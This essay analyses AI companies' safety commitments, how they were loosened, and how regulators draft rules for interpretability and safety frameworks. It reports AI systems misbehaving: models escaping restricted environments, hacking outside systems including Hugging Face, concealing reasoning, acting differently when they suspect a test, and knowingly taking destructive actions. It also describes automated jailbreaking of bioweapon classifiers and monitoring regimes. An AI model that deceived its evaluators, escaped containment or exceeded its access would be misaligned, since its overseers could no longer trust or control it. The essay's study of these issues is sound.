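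Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors did. These safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, controls on who can use less restricted versions of its models, and security measures against theft. Anthropic also required itself to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

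Williams and Freund say Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts with weaker ones and promises more if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. For instance, if Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors have all made such arguments, it will also delay if necessary to match them. But if a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

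The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing bad aims. Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one, doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 anyway, but the new policy no longer required such an analysis at that level of capability.

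### Could one company afford to stop?

Anthropic mainly defends itself by arguing that safety depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, it says, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models or influence the industry. When Anthropic called for a coordinated pause later in 2026, it conceded that pausing alone would be easier but argued that this would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

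The argument depends on how much a lone pause would change everyone else's behaviour. Let $a$ be the risk that the careful company's next model would add, and $\Delta$ the amount by which its pause would increase the risk from other developers. The pause makes the world safer when

$$a>\Delta$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful company's model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 3, for a total of 5. A pause would remove the company's 2 points. If it also raised the rivals' contribution to 6, perhaps because they attracted the company's customers and staff, the total would rise to 6 and the pause would backfire. If the rivals' contribution rose only to 4, the total would fall to 4.

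Anthropic says, correctly, that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe, but a company needs a stronger reason than that to drop its best-known promise. It also admits in version 3.0 that the situation it fears hadn't yet arisen. $\Delta$ might be small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If rivals are partly racing to catch Anthropic, they might slow down a little when Anthropic slows down.

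Anthropic's argument about security also has a gap. To illustrate how hard it might be to meet its higher requirements alone, Anthropic cites RAND's statement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation is roughly Level 4. RAND's statement doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have reached Level 4, though doing so may well have been very expensive.

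Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a different argument, that rigid promises distort judgment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger an expensive safeguard or a pause, the people assessing it have a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. The public then gets a misleading picture of the danger. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he granted that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself not to.

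The concern about distorted judgment is reasonable. By February 2026, Anthropic's assessments of the old research threshold had become more subjective than it liked, and subjective assessments are the most vulnerable to pressure to reach a convenient conclusion. But any requirement with real consequences creates this pressure, including a requirement that a developer understand its model before using it. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the consequences milder. Another remedy would be to keep the consequences and have someone other than the developer make the assessment.

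Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when that was false. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add new measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. They were less worried about losing the promise than they might have been, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

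However, they treat Anthropic's unwillingness to pause as fixed, when the point of a public promise is to create consequences for breaking it. They acknowledge that releasing a model in breach of the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as setting minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

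Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accused Anthropic of breaking trust. The escape clause is only a partial defence. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. A company that puts a promise in its summary and the exception in a footnote can fairly claim to have kept to the text, but it can't complain much when people feel misled. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the company's record to be mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

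### A delay that no promise required

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that, by its own forecast, it had reached the new threshold. Anthropic based this forecast on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version.

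This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had to, after such a declaration no longer implied a pause. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, and American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It's hard to tell whether Anthropic was candid because its safety policy had become less demanding or because securities law required it to be.

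The threshold brought some of Anthropic's plans into effect, including ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It probably did not trigger the company's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. Amodei wrote later that month that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could easily say it lacked clear evidence of a lead.

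Yet on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants legislators to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

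So a company that in February dropped its promise to pause could still slow down in November. The slowdown counts against the strongest form of the collective-action argument, since a leading developer evidently thought it could withstand a six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. The slowdown doesn't refute the argument, because a company might survive a six-week delay but not a year-long one.

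However, nobody outside Anthropic could have demanded the delay, and nobody can stop the company from ending it early. Amodei said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January, but the company will decide what counts as satisfactory. The waiting period has a precise length, but Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and therefore trigger it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

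Other developers also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

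These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's old footnote, and OpenAI disclosed the clause openly. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions.

The same revision dropped a more specific duty. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer required tests on versions of a model that it had fine-tuned to reveal dangerous abilities, unless it planned to release the model's weights. OpenAI hadn't included this in its list of changes.

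An earlier promise from OpenAI included a number. In July 2023, the company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI, over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported for Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this, according to people familiar with its work, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI hadn't specified how much the team should get each year, so it could have provided the rest later, but it had already disbanded the team by the time of Kahn's report.

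OpenAI tightened some of its controls in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a new monitoring system that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the software pauses the work automatically. Executives don't have to apply this precise rule case by case under commercial pressure, which makes it an improvement on a written promise, though the company can still change the software.

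A month before that breach, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI may be right about who should have the final say, but its argument leaves open what a company should do until governments decide.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. The new version also referred only to regular tests, whereas in May 2024 the company had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

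Some revisions weakened Google DeepMind's framework, but the one in September 2025 expanded it. The company added harmful manipulation to the dangers the framework covers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

### The White House commitments

When a company keeps changing its own policy, it is difficult to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the power to amend it. The promises to the White House are useful because their text stayed the same. Seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on significant new models. No company could rewrite the commitments alone, but there was no specified penalty for ignoring them.

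*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

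These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security could get zero because it published nothing about it, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The low scores show that after two years nobody could tell from public evidence whether most companies had kept this commitment, but they don't prove that companies broke it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet their commitments, and they criticise commitments that leave too much unspecified.

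A dispute over what Google meant by "release" shows how a company can interpret an undefined term to suit itself without changing its promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" release and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published a short one in April.

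### Did vague wording cause the loosening?

If vagueness were the main cause, the vague promises should have gone and the precise ones should have survived. That isn't what happened:

| Promise | How precise was it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test every three months | Very | Three days late once, then extended to six months |
| Anthropic: sixfold margin before danger | Very, but hard to measure | Missed in one area, then replaced by a general duty |
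| Anthropic: define the next level's tests in time | Fairly | Withdrawn in March 2025 |
| Anthropic: ASL-4 safeguards | Largely undefined | Abandoned in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: no training or release without acceptable risk | Vague | Removed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed | Narrowed in May 2025, otherwise kept |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of computing power | Numerical, but with no yearly amount | Reportedly never delivered |

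Precise promises failed about as readily as vague ones, so vagueness can't fully explain the failures. Precision may even have contributed to some of them. The three-month deadline and the sixfold margin were awkward to apply, and Anthropic responded to its lapses by asking for more flexibility.

Vague wording made failures harder to see. Anthropic had to admit that it had missed a deadline by three days because anyone with access to its records could count the days. When it abandoned ASL-4, a much more important commitment than the deadline, no one could point to a safeguard it had failed to build, because it had never clearly defined the safeguards.

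A small model helps to separate vagueness from the power to amend and the lack of a penalty. Suppose a company cares only about money. Let $c$ be the cost of keeping a promise, $v$ the chance that outsiders recognise a breach, $L$ the damage to the company's reputation if they do, and $F$ any fine. The company keeps the promise when

$$v(L+F)>c$$

A voluntary promise has no $F$. Vague wording lowers $v$, and the company's power to amend the promise lowers $L$, because openly changing a promise usually looks better than breaking it.

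Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a promise costs a company $500 million and breaking it openly does $1 billion of damage to its reputation. If the promise is precise and outsiders would recognise a breach 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss from breaking it is $900 million, so the company keeps it. If the promise is vague and outsiders would recognise a breach only 20 per cent of the time, the expected loss is $200 million, so the company breaks it. But if the company can first amend the precise promise, at a reputational cost of only $300 million, it will drop that promise too. Now suppose a legal duty is just as vague, but the company can't amend it and a breach carries a fine of $3 billion. The expected loss, including reputational damage, is $800 million, so the company complies with the vague duty even though it would have dropped the precise promise.

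The real cases fit this reasonably well. OpenAI could ignore its numerical promise without amending it, because it faced no fine. The White House commitments show that a fixed text isn't enough either when there is no penalty and breaches are hard to recognise. Anthropic's policy has all these weaknesses. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so outsiders can object but have no vote.

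The model leaves out people who want to keep a promise for its own sake, and they evidently matter. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better software for blocking dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether its models required them. These safeguards were detailed, which probably helped staff build them, but Anthropic also found them affordable and has already paid much of the cost. Their survival therefore can't show whether precise wording would protect a promise that became very expensive to keep.

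## What became of one written promise to use interpretability?

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal close to an understanding requirement, because it involved looking inside models as well as testing their behaviour. The goal was part of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding targets that Anthropic introduced alongside version 3.0 of its RSP. The full wording is in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of targets it has finished, changed or dropped.

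Anthropic called the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that explains how it wants Claude to behave. Part of the goal concerned alignment assessments, in which staff compare a model's tendencies with that document. In the summary, Anthropic promised that these assessments would "incorporate findings" from interpretability research. In the details, which were more demanding, Anthropic said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also said it would thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments. Staff would look for flaws in them, probably by checking whether an assessment could catch models that had been trained to misbehave.

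The target date was 1 October 2026. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. One worry was that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take more time than was available before release. But it thought its existing practices were fairly close to the goal.

"Meaningful signal" is an open standard. It has a clear purpose, which is to learn something that behavioural testing would miss, but Anthropic didn't specify how much it had to learn or how anyone would check. Anthropic amended the goal once, in July, changing only the rule about when it had to publish new versions of the constitution.

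### The grading

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It had red-teamed its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would help alignment most.

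Anthropic didn't say whether interpretability had produced meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods. Its reporting fits the easier promise in the summary, since a system card can feature plenty of interpretability evidence that only confirms what behavioural tests already found.

This is odd, because Anthropic applied that kind of test to another part of the same goal. It checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, as it had promised, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running the check routinely. That is a sensible way to decide whether to keep a method, and the goal invited the same comparison between interpretability and behavioural testing.

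Anthropic called the goal "retired" rather than "completed", which is some evidence that it didn't think it had met the whole goal. It isn't especially strict about the word "completed". In the same update, it used the word for a security project even though it hadn't focused on the physical controls in the project's description. But the shortfall in red-teaming would be enough to explain why Anthropic chose "retired", so we can't tell from the label how it would have marked the interpretability part by itself.

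Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. It gave a different reason for retiring this goal, so the retirement doesn't clearly break that promise, but Anthropic didn't set a new alignment goal at the same time. The one duty it kept was to publish the latest constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on it. The Roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. But the audits no longer have their own target date, and the list doesn't mention interpretability.

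### What internal evidence added

The findings Anthropic published in 2026 are better evidence than its October update. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers examined the model with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed their findings with independent methods, which was wise because these tools can easily produce false descriptions. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks before it set the goal, so it arguably already had an example of "meaningful signal".

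In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Early versions had sometimes taken reckless actions to finish a task. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's tools detected features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion during such behaviour. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, adds that these features were active even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them.

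Anthropic also estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the behavioural test transcripts. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it became more deceptive, with a larger increase than in other recent models. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. The experiment isn't conclusive, because suppressing part of a model's activity can have side effects. However, a tester who saw only the model's ordinary outputs would have had no reason to discount the good results.

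In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes did destructive things in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability indicated the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. Behavioural testing had revealed the destructive actions, but it couldn't easily show whether a model had misunderstood its instructions or knew it was crossing a line. The difference matters because clearer instructions might help in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second.

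On an ordinary reading, these findings provide meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods, and Anthropic could reasonably have claimed that it met that part of its goal. But they mostly explain behaviour that somebody had already noticed, or show that a test is less reliable than it looked. None of them revealed a dangerous tendency that behavioural testing had missed altogether.

Anthropic did give its researchers a chance to make such a discovery. Before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to test it, and pursued about a dozen lines of investigation at once. According to *Section 4a*, they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. A day is very little time to examine a new model, so this result reflects the schedule more than the tools.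 Still, it supports Anthropic's worry that interpretability might not be ready when a decision had to be made.

A stricter reader could therefore decide that Anthropic had failed, and the goal's wording wouldn't settle the disagreement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk thresholds. He agrees that the company's newest model didn't cross the higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what result would have crossed it.

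Outsiders were poorly placed to settle the matter. The day after Anthropic retired the goal, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, so they had no opportunity to run the interpretability tools themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

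### A goal with a stated test

Anthropic set another goal on the same day and did say how it would judge the result. It runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that was at least as good at finding them as all the participants combined. The targets were the classifiers that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic would write a report assessing whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had moderate confidence in meeting it, as it did for the interpretability goal.

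Anthropic finished on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and tested it on eight bounty questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because a system that is good at a question will probably do well against all three classifiers. But even if each question counts only once, a system evenly matched with the best human would come out ahead on all eight only once in 256 attempts.

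Because the goal was fairly specific, readers can also see where the reported result doesn't quite match it. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only classifiers for biological weapons. A system can also beat the best human entry on every question without matching everything hundreds of participants found together, because it might find one excellent jailbreak and miss twenty lesser ones. Anthropic judged that it had met this aggregate test as well and plans to publish a fuller account.

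The wording of these two goals seems to have affected what Anthropic had to report. For jailbreaks, it had committed to a comparison, so it had to report the result. It had no such comparison to report for interpretability, and could grade that goal without mentioning the goal's most demanding phrase.

The stated test may not be why the jailbreak project succeeded. Anthropic wrote both goals, did the work and judged the results, and it could have dropped either goal without penalty. The tasks also differed, although both were labeled "moderate confidence." Anthropic already had a technical approach in mind for finding jailbreaks, and it is relatively easy to check whether a jailbreak works. The bounty also provided human entries to beat. Anthropic may have been able to state a test for that goal because success was easier to measure.

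A test for interpretability would have been harder to write, but not impossible. Anthropic could have given the same model to two teams, supplied only one of them with interpretability tools, and counted the confirmed problems that only that team found. But even excellent tools would score zero on a model with no serious problems. More simply, Anthropic could have listed, for each new model, every conclusion that evidence from the model's internals had changed. That list wouldn't have settled how much signal was "meaningful", but readers could have judged for themselves.

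### Amodei's aim for 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already announced a much more ambitious aim in his 2025 essay. He wrote that by 2027 the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the long run he hoped for a check-up, like a brain scan, that would probably find a wide range of problems. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4, a safety level the company has since abandoned.

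The 2027 date was optimistic even compared with his own bet that reliable diagnosis would arrive within five to ten years, or some time between 2030 and 2035. The two statements may describe different levels of reliability, but he didn't define either level.

To find out whether Anthropic had met the aim, somebody would need to know what share of a model's problems interpretability detects, and nobody has a complete list of any model's problems. One way round this is to have the interpretability team submit a sealed list of predicted problems before release, then wait a year to see what users, outside testers and behavioural audits turn up. Let $n$ be the number of serious problems that these others confirm and $m$ the number of those that were on the sealed list. The detection rate is then roughly

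$$\frac{m}{n}$$

If the others confirm 20 problems and the list had 8 of them, the rate is 40 per cent, which isn't "most". A list with 15 would be fairly impressive, unless it also contained hundreds of false alarms.

Even this would leave out the most important cases. A hidden aim that never affected the model's behaviour during the year would not be among the 20. If researchers had found it using interpretability and put it on the sealed list, nobody else could confirm it, and it would look just like a false alarm.

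Some incidents in 2026 show how far practice was from this kind of test. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case was discovered in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those but found no other cases as serious.

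Anthropic found these incidents by searching records of what the models had done. An interpretability tool can't detect anything in transcripts it isn't applied to, so this isn't a failure of interpretability. But the numbers give some idea of what "reliably" would require. A tool that scanned all 481 million transcripts and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms, compared with four real incidents.

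Detecting a problem also doesn't prevent it from doing harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but the models still had both when a misconfigured test gave them access to the internet.

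In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the disclosures of the incidents had made it less sure of its models. If its tools had already been detecting most problems reliably, four incidents involving known tendencies should have changed its estimate less.

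On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular problems.

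Lindsey's reasons suggest that the 2027 aim is becoming more urgent and perhaps harder to reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. The team still has this work to do, so it probably can't yet reliably detect most problems. If "by 2027" meant before the year began, it had less than a month left.

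With this change of priorities, two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from the kind of complete explanation that a strict understanding requirement would demand. The change may still serve Amodei's aim, or even bring it closer, because a monitor can detect deception without anyone being able to explain the rest of the model.

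## Which mixtures of rule and standard could bind while the science changes?

A rule that names an interpretability technique can go out of date within two years, and a standard of "sufficient understanding" leaves the adjudicator with no agreed example of what passes. But a drafter can use both forms in the same law, writing some duties as rules and others as standards. Regulators of banks, factories and food have long done this, and some AI laws already do.

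### Precise procedures around an open aim

One approach is to leave the aim open and specify the steps a company must take towards it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, largely works this way. Developers can follow this voluntary code to meet their duties under the AI Act. The part on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a very open standard, under which a company that has signed the Code may proceed with a model only if the risks are "acceptable".

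The steps are much more precise. The company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It must also describe the conditions under which its argument for proceeding would no longer hold. That last duty would suit a requirement that developers understand their models, because a developer that has stated in advance what would prove it wrong will find it harder to explain away an awkward result.

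The main weakness is that the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It can complete every step on time and still accept a risk that most people would reject. The AI Office can quickly check the dates and count the samples, so it may focus on those rather than on the criteria.

### Safe harbours

The Code also contains a small safe harbour, like the sample forms in American credit law. Companies must "clearly define responsibilities" for managing risk. The Code presumes they have done so if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it doesn't also run research or product development. This works well because anybody can check these conditions on an organisation chart.

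The AI Act reserves its "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow approved technical standards. Until those exist, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that they can also use other appropriate methods. People sometimes overstate the Code's protection by describing the whole of it as a safe harbour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that following it brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

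California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a safe harbour for incident reporting. The state may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version and meet California's reporting duty that way. If it then fails to follow the federal version, it breaks California law, even if the federal document was only guidance.

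Companies tend to choose a safe harbour even when they could satisfy the open duty in a better way. They would have to persuade an official that the better way complies, whereas passing the test specified in the safe harbour guarantees compliance, so most lawyers will recommend the test. If it turns out to measure the wrong thing, the whole industry will be relying on it.

### Best available techniques

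A law can instead require whatever technique is best at the time and leave the details to an annex that officials reissue. The EU regulates pollution from large factories this way. Permits must be based on the "best available techniques", and the Commission publishes reference documents with the emission levels that those techniques achieve. It aims to revise each document within eight years, and authorities then have four years to update permits accordingly.

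That timetable would be far too slow for interpretability. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even this is slow, because the drafting took nine months. An annex written the same way and reissued every two years would rely on science up to 33 months old by the time it was replaced.

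"Best available" is also a relative test, a deeper problem that reissuing the annex more often would not fix. Unlike the best available smoke filter, which does remove smoke, the best available interpretability tool may miss most dangerous flaws, and a developer that used it would still comply. The Code has the same weakness because it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, without requiring that the forefront be good enough.

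German nuclear law requires the precautions that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court held, in a case about a reactor at Kalkar, that the authorities must refuse a licence if engineers can't yet build a necessary precaution. Under a similar requirement for understanding AI, developers would have to know whatever is necessary for safety, even if current tools can't provide that knowledge. The drawback is that regulators may have to refuse approval for a long time.

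### Plans that companies write

Regulators can also require each company to write its own plan for controlling a danger, then inspect the plan and check that the company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that this suits industries where companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the results they care about. Food safety is their main example. American seafood processors must work out where contamination could enter, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records that inspectors can examine.

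Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning helps. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared American factories in states that did and didn't require plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Factories that had to write plans cut their toxic releases more, but the advantage faded after about six years, perhaps because the first plans had already identified the cheap improvements.

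Interpretability fits the conditions that Coglianese and Lazer describe, since developers' models differ and nobody can measure understanding directly. But an official reading a developer's interpretability plan lacks the knowledge to recognise one that won't work, whereas a seafood inspector knows which temperatures kill bacteria. The official may therefore end up checking only whether the plan exists and whether staff followed it.

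### Holding companies to their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes this approach further by making a company's published safety framework legally binding. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. The subjects include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight, but they don't include understanding how the model works.

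The law also requires each new frontier model to come with a report that summarises the developer's risk assessments. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect.

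Earlier drafts were stricter. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions, includes a draft that would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and hire independent auditors every year from 2030. The final law requires neither. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and limited some categories of reportable incident to those causing actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the Attorney General lost the power to update definitions. A state department can now only recommend updates to the Legislature, so the computing threshold will remain at $10^{26}$ until legislators change it.

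The narrowing soon mattered, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, though other categories might sometimes apply.

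New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California may soon require more. In November 2026, it released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

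### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public argument about whether a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect, and it was about the meaning of a few words. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law.

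Under the Midas Project's interpretation, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs special safeguards against misalignment, such as measures to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that category, and OpenAI appears to have released it without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, so it concluded that the model didn't need the safeguards. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model.

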